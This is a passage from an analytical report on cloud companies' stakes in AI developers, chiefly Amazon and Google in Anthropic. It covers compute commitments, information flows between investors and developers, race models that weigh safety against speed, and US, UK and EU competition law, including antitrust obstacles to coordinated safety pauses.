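Despite these pressures, Anthropic could afford to delay a model by a few months. It reported $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments for the third quarter, and it raised about $107 billion more, before costs, from the listing and the placement. Together, these sums would cover more than two years of its compute commitments, though not its other expenses. A pause of several years would be much harder, because those commitments average more than $100 billion a year through 2030.

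Anthropic can also choose how to use the capacity, because a spending commitment doesn't in itself require it to train a more capable model. It could use the chips to serve existing customers or do safety research. A reviewer should check whether a contract sets a minimum spend for each year or only for the whole period, since a developer with a single long-term minimum could spend less during a pause and catch up later.

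The SpaceX contracts give Anthropic the most room to cut back quickly. At full capacity they will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than the average minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined. From early 2027, either company can cancel them on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX, a competitor, could also take back a large part of Anthropic's computing power within three months.

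### What would have happened without the investment

Suppliers have long lent customers money to buy their products. Most such loans are unremarkable, but they can lead customers to buy more than they need. In the late 1990s the equipment maker Lucent lent heavily to Winstar, a young telecoms company that was building its network. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001. In 2009 a US appeals court upheld a finding that Lucent had pressured Winstar into buying equipment it did not yet need. The closest risk in AI is that a developer orders more computing capacity than it can use safely because its supplier is also paying for the order.

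A more serious objection is that developers would have bought the compute anyway. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX support this, as does its plan to lease chips in data centers that other companies will run for it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent under that plan at $125.2 billion over five years. The objection is stronger now than in 2023, when Anthropic had little revenue and the investments were close in size to the commitments. Today the investors' money probably affects when Anthropic gets its chips, and from whom, more than how many it eventually buys. Timing still matters in a race because a developer that gets chips a year earlier can train its next model sooner.

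If a developer slowed down, the supplier could also sell some of the capacity to other customers. Resale protects the supplier, as the investor in the FTC staff's study expected, but it helps the developer only if the contract reduces the developer's bill when the supplier finds another buyer. Anthropic's minimums for Amazon and Google allow "certain adjustments and exceptions", in Zinner's words, and a reviewer should find out whether resale is one of them.

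Resale may do little to slow the race as a whole. AIStockWire counts $248 billion in Amazon contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI. If Anthropic paused and gave up capacity, Amazon could offer those chips to OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival.

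## Trace what the investor learns

A company that owns shares in a rival and sells it compute learns things that other competitors don't, such as how the rival trains its models and how many chips it will need in two years. This can help the investor catch up. It can also show that the rival is further ahead, or more careful, than the investor had assumed.

The best evidence again comes from the FTC staff's study. Because staff blacked out most names, many of its findings apply to "at least one" unidentified partnership. The documents end in September 2024, and the companies may have closed some channels and opened others after that.

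### Channels between the companies

Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology, in some cases with the right to test or sell it. The documents mention model specifications, training methods, and processes for testing and deploying models. Early in one partnership, the investor listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among possible collaborations. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. A more efficient pretraining method would let the investor build a stronger model with the chips it already has.

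Engineers can pass on know-how that documents leave out. At least one partnership let each company place employees on the other's teams, where they could spend most of their time. One company called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property. Another wanted senior engineers and data scientists to work with its partner on training, fine-tuning and new model architectures.

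An investor can also learn from its partner's model outputs. At least one investor had access to them and planned to train its own models on them. It thought this "could both accelerate our development efforts" and show it how valuable high-quality training data was. This technique, called distillation, can pass on some of a model's abilities without revealing how the developer achieved them. The study records the plan but not whether the investor carried it out.

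At least one investor could also see detailed commercial information about its partner, including customer counts and weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One company described developers' financial information as "very sensitive".

Forecasts of computing needs help a cloud company decide where to build data centers and what to put in them. One investor called its partnership a "crystal ball" that showed these needs several years ahead. The forecasts also give the investor some idea of the size of the models a developer plans to train, long before it releases them.

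Joint chip design reveals some of the same plans, because a developer has to explain what its future models will need. Anthropic has said it works closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design company, on future generations of Trainium. Amazon can then use the improved chips for its own models.

Cloud companies can learn some things about AI developers without owning a stake in them, so selling a stake would not cut off this information. All three investors run marketplaces that sell many developers' models alongside their own. At least one tracked how often customers used its own models compared with other companies', and used the results in business decisions. Microsoft's marketplace offered nearly 1,700 models in May 2024, including many from developers it had never invested in.

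Anthropic's final prospectus indicates that the marketplaces were still giving the cloud companies information in November 2026. Lichtenberg quotes its warning that they give these companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". It also warns that the companies may gain insight into Anthropic's operations that could inform their competing efforts. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so these warnings are not evidence that Amazon or Google has misused any information. But the marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue has quadrupled since 2023, and the cloud companies can now see much more of its business, although each sees only its own part.

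Funding terms can also give the investor information. Some of Google's funding for Anthropic depends on Anthropic's revenue, so Google presumably receives the figures needed to check it. Anthropic is now listed and has to publish quarterly results, so Google's advantage in financial information is mostly that it may get the figures earlier and in more detail.

### Copying the partner or relying on it

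The FTC documents show two plans for using a partner's technology. One investor saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, a plan that speeds up its research. Executives at another investor agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when the company had already invested in a developer, so under that plan the partnership replaces some of the investor's own research.

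Any slowdown from the second plan doesn't seem to have lasted, since all three investors now develop competing models. Developers also had reason to expect copying. One company noted the risk of investors "cloning" their partners' research in an internal document, and an investor noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it.

### How knowing a rival's capabilities affects safety

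Copying narrows the gap between two companies, and just knowing the size of the gap can change how they behave. Armstrong and colleagues compared three versions of their race model, in which teams trade safety for a better chance of finishing first. In the first version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own; in the second, each team knows only its own; and in the third, each team knows every team's capability.

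Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.1 higher than the follower's, and enmity is 0.5, so a rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can overtake it by choosing just under 0.3. The follower's AI would work with a probability of almost 0.3, while losing would be worth 0.2 to the follower (half of 0.4). The follower therefore prefers to choose the lower safety level and win.

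To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile. This happens at 0.2. The follower would have to drop to 0.1 to win, and losing is also worth 0.1. In general:

leader's safety = lead/enmity

The leader's safety reaches its maximum of 1 once its lead is at least as large as the enmity. In the example, the risk of disaster is 80%. If information from the leader helped the follower close half the gap, the leader's safety would fall to 0.1 and the risk would rise to 90%.

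A stake can offset part of this if the follower holds it. Only the follower's enmity matters, because the leader is trying to make overtaking unattractive to the follower. If the follower owns 14% of the leader, its enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.43 and the leader's safety rises from 0.20 to 0.23. That gain disappears if the follower also learns enough to narrow the gap by 14%. If the leader instead owns 14% of the follower, the leader's safety doesn't change.

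The next table gives the average risk of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. As before, when capability has a low weight, cutting corners matters more than skill.

| Enmity | Weight of capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
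| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but AI developers know a good deal about their own models, so the last two columns are more realistic. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge only in the third row, where both enmity and the weight of capability are low. When enmity is low, even a small lead discourages a follower who knows about it. Cross-investment lowers enmity, which moves companies towards this case, though a 14% stake doesn't move them far.

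These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. It models two states racing for a dangerous military technology, but the states face the same choice between safety and speed as the teams. A quantity called decisiveness measures how reliably better performance wins. With a lead of 0.1 in performance, the paper's formula gives the leader a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 99% at 50.

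Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities makes rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart, but leads them to cut safety to win if they discover they are close. The second effect is strong only if decisiveness is high, meaning that a small improvement in performance greatly changes the odds of winning. In their main illustration, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness was above about 6, and safer when it was below.

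Openness between developers probably reduces risk in a market that resembles the proportional contest, where decisiveness is low, but openness between two close rivals is dangerous in a market closer to the all-pay auction. The effect of openness can also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that decisiveness rises as researchers become surer of what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published key results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending far more on speed relative to safety.

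Both models compare cases in which the rivals know the same amount about each other. But in a cross-investment, the investor usually learns more than the investee. Google may learn what chips Anthropic will need next year without revealing its plans for Gemini, and OpenAI would learn nothing from either company. If Google learned that it was only slightly behind, it would have a reason to hurry, and Anthropic might not know that it needed to respond.

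### Checking a rival's restraint

Information can also slow a race by correcting an exaggerated view of a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force privately estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States quickly built up its own missile force. When it learned in 1961 that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But accurate information can also speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the US government that the Soviet satellite program was further along than it had thought, and President Eisenhower gave the delayed American program a higher priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

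If two developers agreed to slow down, each would want proof that the other was keeping its promise. That proof requires facts such as how many chips a company is using, whether it has started a large training run, and how its newest models perform in safety tests, but not its training methods. The table gives a rough judgement of how useful each kind of information is for copying a rival and for checking whether it has slowed down.

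| Information | Copying | Checking restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and model specifications | High | Low |
| Embedded engineers' knowledge | High | Medium |
| Model outputs | High | Low |
| Joint chip design | Medium | Low |
| Revenue and customer counts | Low | Low |
| Forecasts of computing needs | Low | Medium |
| Actual use of chips | Low | High, if it covers every supplier |
| Results of safety tests | Low | High |

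Most of the channels in the FTC staff's study are better suited to copying a developer's work than to checking whether it is holding back. A cloud company can measure how much of its own capacity a developer uses, but Amazon accounts for only about 12% of Anthropic's compute commitments, so Anthropic could pause training on Amazon's chips and continue on Google's or SpaceX's. Anthropic can't measure how much capacity Amazon and Google use for their own models, so it couldn't check whether they were holding back too.

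An outside evaluator could give each company proof about the other without helping either copy the other. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic indicates in its S-1 that it will accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders assessing a developer's work from inside the company, but will take other steps to pace frontier development only if the whole industry does. Evaluators may see as much as an investor's embedded engineers, but they don't return to a company that sells competing models.

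Early knowledge of a rival's unreleased models would also help enforce an agreement, because a company could respond to a broken promise before its rival built a large lead. That knowledge could also help a follower catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of races between states, concludes that a moderately hostile or less capable follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. An agreement should therefore let companies check how capable a rival's model is without finding out how the rival built it.

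### Whether the safeguards hold

A common safeguard is for the investor to use separate teams. At least one investor in the FTC staff's study said it had used different teams for the investment and the cloud contract, though the documents cast doubt on how separate such decisions were.

Even if those teams were separate, protecting the developer's research would require another barrier, between the staff who support the developer and the staff who build the investor's own models. A reviewer should ask whether the two groups share managers or data systems, and how long an embedded engineer has to wait before joining the investor's model team. Such barriers don't apply to the investor's top leadership. At least one investor's board, which also oversees the company's own AI business, received forecasts of its partner's revenue.

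Confidentiality terms usually stop an investor from passing information to others, but not necessarily from using it. A licence may permit that use. In November 2023, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation" and could do alone what the companies had been doing together. A developer that wants to prevent copying needs a clause that limits what the investor can use its information for.

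Employees can also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, which was the central issue in Waymo's dispute with Uber. Rijo found that Anthropic's employees lose their Class E voting stock if they go to work for a competitor. This may discourage some from leaving, but it does not stop an Amazon or Google engineer who works with Anthropic from taking knowledge back to a team at their own company.

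Anthropic's stock market listing shows how hard it can be to limit who learns confidential information. According to a Reuters report cited in *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic told some of its 22 underwriting banks to use only four senior bankers each, probably because it feared leaks, but the banks found a way around the limit. Anthropic also asked senior bank officers to sign papers barring core deal staff from working with rivals, including OpenAI, for six months after the listing, and at least one banker refused to sign.

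Anthropic had more success controlling documents. Most banks had to read them on a platform that logged who opened each page, marked every document with the banker's name and blocked saving. A developer could ask for similar controls on the technical documents it shares with an investor. These controls wouldn't limit what embedded engineers learn from working alongside the developer's staff, so the developer would still need rules on which projects those engineers can join and what they can work on afterwards.

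## Check the stake against competition law

Amazon's stake in Anthropic could break US competition law if owning the shares substantially weakened Amazon's own efforts to compete, even if Amazon never influenced Anthropic or misused anything it learned. In the European Union, such a stake would usually escape merger review. As of early December 2026, no competition authority had made an investor sell its shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, though the US government had briefly asked a court to make Google do so.

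### The US test for buying part of a rival

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which appears in the U.S. Code (2024) as *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another*, bars a company from buying "the whole or any part" of another company's stock if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The law sets no minimum stake. The government has to show that harm is likely, not that it has already happened.

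Section 7 exempts shares bought "solely for investment", as long as the owner doesn't use them "by voting or otherwise" to substantially lessen competition. A pension fund with 1% of Anthropic would easily qualify. Amazon has no voting rights, but it would struggle to show that it invested only for financial return, because it is also Anthropic's supplier, chip design partner and distributor.

The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC both enforce section 7. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 11*, part of the merger guidelines that the two agencies share, describes three ways in which a partial stake can harm competition:

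- The investor can influence the investee. Even a non-voting stake may give it "opportunities to prevent, delay, or discourage important competitive initiatives".
- The investor competes less hard itself. It might drop a new product feature, for example, because winning customers from the investee would lower the value of its shares.
- The investor sees confidential information, which it can use to coordinate with the investee or to copy its plans.

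Both agencies said in February 2025 that they would keep these guidelines, according to The Fashion Law's *Merger Guidelines*. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and Guideline 11 doesn't specify how large a stake must be before the agencies object.

A reviewer can roughly gauge the size of the problem with the index that the agencies use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, so a merger between companies with 30% and 20% of a market raises it by 2 × 30 × 20, or 1,200. The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 in a market where the index is above 1,800.

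Salop and O'Brien adapted the index to partial stakes. For a silent stake, the index rises by the stake multiplied by the two market shares. If Anthropic had 30% of a market and Amazon 20% (invented figures), Amazon's 14.6% stake would add 88 points, or 142 if all its notes converted. If Amazon controlled Anthropic completely with the same 14.6% stake, the increase would be about 4,200, far more than if the two companies merged. The agencies' presumption applies only to mergers, so a result below 100 doesn't make a partial stake lawful.

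### How courts and agencies judged earlier stakes

The chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and also sold it paints and fabrics. The government sued in 1949 and lost in the trial court. In 1957 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of another company's stock, whether or not the two compete. By the late 1940s du Pont was supplying about two-thirds of General Motors' paint, and the Court concluded that its shares had helped it win the business. In 1961 the Court ordered du Pont to sell the shares.

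The Court also decided that the government can challenge a stake whenever it threatens competition, even decades after the purchase. The FTC could therefore judge Amazon's and Google's 2023 investments in Anthropic by their effects today. But du Pont's rivals had lost most of General Motors' paint orders, while Amazon accounts for only about 12% of Anthropic's compute commitments, so the FTC would have difficulty arguing that Amazon's shares have shut other suppliers out.

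Gillette's stake in a competing razor maker is a closer match. In 1989 Gillette helped finance a Dutch company, Eemland, that was buying Wilkinson Sword's razor business. Gillette received 22.9% of Eemland in non-voting shares and lent it money. The DOJ sued in January 1990. Gillette gave up its plan to buy Wilkinson Sword's US business, and a settlement let it keep the stake as long as it did not try to influence Eemland.

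European authorities took a stricter view of the same stake. The UK's Monopolies and Mergers Commission recommended in 1991 that Gillette sell it, and the European Commission ordered the sale in 1992. The European Commission was concerned about the loans and Gillette's rights over future share sales as well as the shares. Amazon's convertible notes and supply contracts with Anthropic could raise similar concerns.

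Northwest Airlines' stake in Continental was almost the opposite of Amazon's in Anthropic. In 1998 Northwest bought about 14% of Continental's equity, which carried more than half of the votes. The DOJ sued, and in 2000, after the trial had begun, Northwest agreed to sell most of the shares. It could keep no more than 7% of the votes, and there were limits on how it could use them. An owner has the strongest reason to hold an investee back when it has full control but only a small economic interest, and Northwest's position resembled that.

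Guideline 11 also cites a case in which Dairy Farmers of America owned half of each of two dairies that competed to supply milk to schools in Kentucky and Tennessee. After the government sued, the company gave up its votes in one of them. A federal appeals court held in 2005 that an owner without control can still lessen competition. The company then agreed to sell its stake in that dairy.

| Investor and investee | Stake | Votes | Result |
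|---|---|---|---|
| Du Pont, General Motors | 23% | Yes | Supreme Court ordered sale in 1961 |
| Gillette, Wilkinson Sword's new owner | 22.9% | None | Kept with restrictions in the US; European Commission ordered sale |
| Northwest, Continental | About 14% | Majority | Sold most of the stake in a 2000 settlement |
| Dairy Farmers of America, Southern Belle | 50% | None after revision | Sold after losing an appeal |
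| Amazon, Anthropic | 14.6% | None | No public challenge |

A US case based on Amazon's stake alone would be difficult, because the stake is smaller than the one the DOJ let Gillette keep. The government would have a better chance with internal documents showing that an investor had cut back its own models because of its stake. The executives in the FTC staff's study who saw no sense in "double-spending" on generative AI came close to saying this, though any slowdown does not seem to have lasted.

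### Shared directors and merger filings

Section 8 of the Clayton Act (*Interlocking directorates and officers* in the U.S. Code) bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at once. Unlike section 7, it doesn't require the government to show that competition is likely to suffer. Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Chronicle* (2023) describes the ban as absolute, with some exceptions, and notes that the EU has no equivalent.

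Congress added exceptions for small overlaps in 1990. One applies if either company's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales. Amazon's sales were $638 billion in 2024, so it could have sold almost $13 billion of products that compete with Anthropic's that year and still qualified. The exception may therefore allow a huge company and a much smaller rival to share a director, even if they compete closely in AI.

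Section 8 mentions directors and officers but not board observers, such as the one Microsoft had at OpenAI until July 2024. However, Guideline 11 lists the right to observe board meetings among the rights that can make a stake harmful under section 7. In January 2025, the FTC and the DOJ told the court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a section 8 claim can continue even after the shared director has resigned.

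US law also requires companies to notify the agencies before many large share purchases and then wait, usually for 30 days. In 2026 the requirement starts at $133.9 million, but it applies only to voting shares, so Amazon and Google could probably put billions into Anthropic's non-voting stock without filing. Convertible notes don't need a filing either, unless they convert into voting shares.

A purchase made without a filing can still be challenged in court later, but the agencies lose the chance to examine it in advance. In early 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down a new notification form that required much more information. The agencies are now considering another, as Koenig (2026) reported in *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking*. But a longer form wouldn't bring the stakes in Anthropic to their attention unless Congress also extended the filing requirement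 to non-voting shares.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a stake that gives the investor "material influence" over the other company's policy, which is well short of control. The CMA presumes material influence above 25% of the votes and may investigate stakes of 15% or more, and occasionally smaller ones. It also considers board seats, contracts and financial dependence, so a non-voting stake can qualify. The companies must also meet a UK size threshold, based on either the investee's UK sales or the companies' combined share of a market.

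The CMA examined all three partnerships in the FTC staff's study and took none of them further, each time for a different reason:

- **Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024.** Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million threshold at the time, and the companies' combined market share was too small. The CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence.
- **Google and Anthropic, November 2024.** The CMA concluded that Google had not acquired material influence.
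- **Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025.** The CMA found that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, too long ago to review. A later step up to control would have counted as a new merger, but Microsoft had not taken that step.

None of these decisions established that a partnership was harmless to competition. The CMA decided only whether it had the power to investigate, and it said that its decision on Microsoft did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

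The CMA's reason for dropping the Amazon case almost certainly no longer applies. The UK sales threshold is now £100 million, and Anthropic's worldwide revenue reached an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would pass the threshold if about 0.2% of its sales came from the UK. If Amazon bought more of Anthropic, the case would probably depend on whether Amazon had material influence over the company, and Anthropic's reliance on Amazon's chips and marketplace would be relevant evidence. The CMA generally has four months to act after a completed deal becomes public.

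In 2025 the UK government said it would change the law to make the material influence and market share tests more predictable. A narrower definition of material influence would make non-voting stakes harder to review.

### The European Union

EU merger rules apply only when a company gains control, which means lasting "decisive influence" over another business. In 2024 the European Commission concluded that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had not given it control. Amazon and Google have even less formal power at Anthropic, so their stakes would very likely fall outside the rules too.

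In 2014 the European Commission proposed extending merger review to some non-controlling stakes in competitors, but it dropped the idea after businesses objected to the extra paperwork. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in its *M&A Annual Review 2025* that EU merger review had stayed largely the same that year, with some changes possible. The Commission began revising its merger guidelines in May 2025. New guidelines can change how it assesses the deals it already reviews, but EU lawmakers would have to amend the merger regulation to cover non-controlling stakes.

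The Commission can still act on what the companies do after the investment. In June 2025 it fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million. Delivery Hero had bought a minority stake in Glovo in 2018, which was legal, but over the next four years the two agreed not to hire each other's staff, exchanged confidential information and divided up national markets. This was the first time the Commission had punished companies for using a minority stake in a competitor in this way. Amazon and Google would take a similar risk if they used their links with Anthropic to agree on prices, hiring or release dates.

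Some member states have stricter merger rules than the EU. Germany can review stakes of 25% or more, and smaller ones that give the investor "competitively significant influence". Its competition authority decided in November 2023 that it could not review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI because OpenAI had hardly any business in Germany when Microsoft first invested. It added that it might review the investment if Microsoft increased its influence.

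### What followed the FTC study

The FTC staff's study was market research and did not find that anyone had broken the law. The FTC ordered the study in January 2024, using its power to demand information without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The staff wrote that the study was "not a formal legal or economic analysis" of the partnerships.

FTC commissioners voted 5–0 in January 2025 to let staff publish the report, but the two Republicans objected to its section on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He still wanted the FTC to stop the largest technology companies from controlling AI developers "in order to blunt any potential competitive threats". In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa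 Holyoak* (2025), Holyoak agreed with him and suggested future research on whether contracts between these companies restrict free speech.

Ferguson became chairman three days later. In *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs thought the study's limits made it a weak basis for a case, but noted that the incoming majority continued to criticize the largest companies. FTC staff had left several questions for later, including how cloud companies share information between their AI, investment and cloud teams. The FTC has not publicly brought a case over any of the three partnerships since then.

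US authorities came closest to forcing a sale in their search monopoly case against Google. In November 2024 the DOJ asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt its ability to raise money and compete. In March 2025 the DOJ dropped the request, saying it might have unintended consequences for AI, and asked only for advance notice of future investments. The court's ruling that September let Google keep its stake in Anthropic.

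The DOJ first treated Google's stake as a threat to competition, then worried that removing it would weaken one of Google's competitors. Any regulator considering a forced sale today would face the same problem. The answer may be different now that Anthropic can raise money on the stock market, but a forced sale of 1.77 billion shares could still lower the price Anthropic gets for new shares.

The FTC's 2026 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI concern consumer protection, not ownership. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency sent demands for testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Because the FTC also enforces competition law, readers could easily mistake these demands for a follow-up to the study. An investigation under section 7 or 8 would be a sign that the FTC had reopened the question of ownership.

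Lina Khan, who ordered the study as FTC chair and left in January 2025, renewed her criticism when Anthropic listed its shares. Lichtenberg reports that she told Axios the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Anthropic's prospectus partly supports her claim, since it describes conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

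Anthropic's main defense is that having several large investors makes it independent of each of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2024 that Anthropic was less closely tied to one investor than OpenAI was to Microsoft, according to PYMNTS. The Information reported, while Khan still led the FTC, that Google and Amazon had no access to the weights of Anthropic's models, whereas Microsoft had the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4. These points answer the concern about control and part of the concern about information, but not the concern that Amazon and Google may compete less hard because they own part of Anthropic.

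Competition law may also have encouraged these stakes. In January 2024, GZERO Media's *Antitrust regulators zero in on AI* quoted an expert who thought the FTC's scrutiny of large deals made investments more attractive relative to takeovers. If so, stricter merger rules could lead to more cross-investment unless they also cover non-voting shares.

Even if federal agencies don't act against a stake, US states can sue under federal antitrust law or their own, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains, and so can private companies. The stakes have gone unchallenged so far, but a board member should not treat that as approval.

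### When weaker competition is the goal

In the earlier example of two equal rivals, a 14% stake reduced the investor's spending by 14.5%. Guideline 11 treats this kind of effect as a harm, so a competition authority could object to a stake for the same reason that someone who fears an unsafe race would welcome it.

This conflict also affects what companies say about their stakes. An investor's best defense under section 7 is that its money helped the investee compete harder, which is also an argument that the stake speeds up the race. If an executive wrote that the stake let the company slow down, the government could use the document as evidence against the deal. Public statements and carefully worded internal memos are therefore poor evidence that a stake has no slowing effect.

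US courts have been unwilling to accept safety as a reason for weaker competition. A society of professional engineers barred its members from quoting prices until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense. It held that the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements, rests on the assumption that competition improves safety along with everything else, and that only Congress could decide otherwise.

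The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies only to agreements, so a developer can slow down on its own without breaking it, but two developers that promise each other to slow down may break it. Courts treat the most harmful kinds of agreement, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as automatically illegal, whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

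In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) applied these rules to four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each version, developers would stop work on certain models when tests revealed dangerous capabilities and restart only after taking adequate precautions.

| Form of pause | How it works | Risk under US antitrust law |
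|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails | High, because it resembles an illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs only with an auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Significant, but developers have an arguable defense |
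| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

The defense of the shared auditor relies on an exception the Supreme Court recognized in a case about college football. Sports teams have to agree on some limits, such as the number of players and games, or there would be nothing to sell. Courts therefore judge those limits under the rule of reason. Developers could argue that AI also needs some common limits to be usable, and that an independent auditor with objective tests leaves them no room to collude. The comparison is imperfect because a football match requires two teams, while a developer can release a model without help from its rivals.

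A good motive would not make an agreement on prices legal either. Felstead thinks a court could find illegal price fixing if two developers promised not to undercut each other so that both could afford more safety research. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that is close to AGI, which raises another problem. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and that could turn the promise into an agreement to limit output.

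Most other safety cooperation is easier to defend because it doesn't reduce what companies produce. Developers can test each other's models, report accidents and near misses, share methods for making models safer, and write common standards. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of legal trouble.

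The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that lose a lawsuit may have to pay only actual damages rather than triple damages. Felstead thinks a well-designed safety project could qualify. But the law excludes agreements that restrict output, so it protects joint testing but not the joint pause that might follow when a model fails.

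Companies also lack current guidance on what is allowed. The FTC and the DOJ withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over a dissent from Ferguson. On 23 February 2026, the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The FTC invited comments on topics including joint licensing, algorithmic pricing and information sharing. It did not list AI safety, but a developer could raise it under information sharing.

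Until new guidelines appear, a developer can ask the DOJ to review a specific plan and say whether it would object. A favorable answer would reduce the legal risk but not remove it, because states and private companies could still sue. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the research law to allow temporary pauses linked to specific dangers, or exempt the sharing of information about AI risks, as it did for information about cyber threats in 2015.

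Cross-investment makes an agreement to slow down harder to defend. According to Guideline 11, coordination becomes more likely when confidential information flows both ways between investor and investee. Amazon and Anthropic would each need that information to verify that the other was slowing down. An outside evaluator would reduce the risk, but a promise to pause together could still count as a limit on output.

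A legal requirement to pause would remove that risk. The White House accord of September 2026 does not remove it, because the accord is voluntary and does not limit the pace of research. Developers who arranged an industry-wide slowdown among themselves would need a legal defense that no US court has yet tested for AI.

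## Compare the prediction with other industries

The contest models predict that a company with a 15% stake in its only rival will compete somewhat less hard, while the rival carries on much as before or speeds up. Companies in many industries have bought stakes in their competitors, and economists have studied the effects. Most found softer competition, but the company that competed less hard was not always the one the models predict.

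This evidence has two main limits. First, most studies measure prices, because governments and companies record them, and very few measure how fast or how carefully a company developed something. A price rise suggests that rivals have stopped undercutting each other, but not that their engineers have slowed down. Second, the well-known cases are mostly stakes that ended in a lawsuit, a fine or a boardroom fight, because journalists and regulators seldom write about stakes that changed nothing. These cases can show how a stake affected a rivalry, but not how often that happens.

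### Prices after a company buys into a rival

Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic is close to the average in the largest US study of companies buying minority stakes in their rivals. *The Product Market Impact of Minority Stake Acquisitions* (Nain and Wang, 2016) examined 774 such stakes, averaging about 15%, that manufacturers bought between 1980 and 2010. It compared prices and profit margins in each industry before and after the purchases, allowing for costs, wages, demand and full mergers. Prices were 2% higher afterwards and margins 0.7% higher, but only in industries that are hard for new competitors to enter.

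Rising demand could both raise prices and prompt companies to buy into their rivals. Nain and Wang accept that they can't rule this out from their industry figures, so they also looked at share prices around each announcement. Over two days, the companies' customers lost about 0.35% of their value, while competitors that took no part in the deal gained 0.15%. Investors apparently expected the whole industry to charge more.

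Only 13% of the stakes were purely financial. About two-thirds came with a business agreement, such as shared distribution or joint product development, so the shares alone may not explain the higher prices. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic also come with such agreements. The barrier to entry exists in AI too, at least for the most capable models, which few companies can afford to train. It is lower for simpler tasks, where customers can switch to models that anyone can download.

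The best-known dispute in this field concerns common ownership of airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2014), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, followed US routes over time and found that fares rose when competing airlines gained more shareholders in common. Their estimates imply fares 3% to 12% higher than under separate owners. As a check, they used only the ownership changes caused by the fund manager BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors, a deal unrelated to any particular route.

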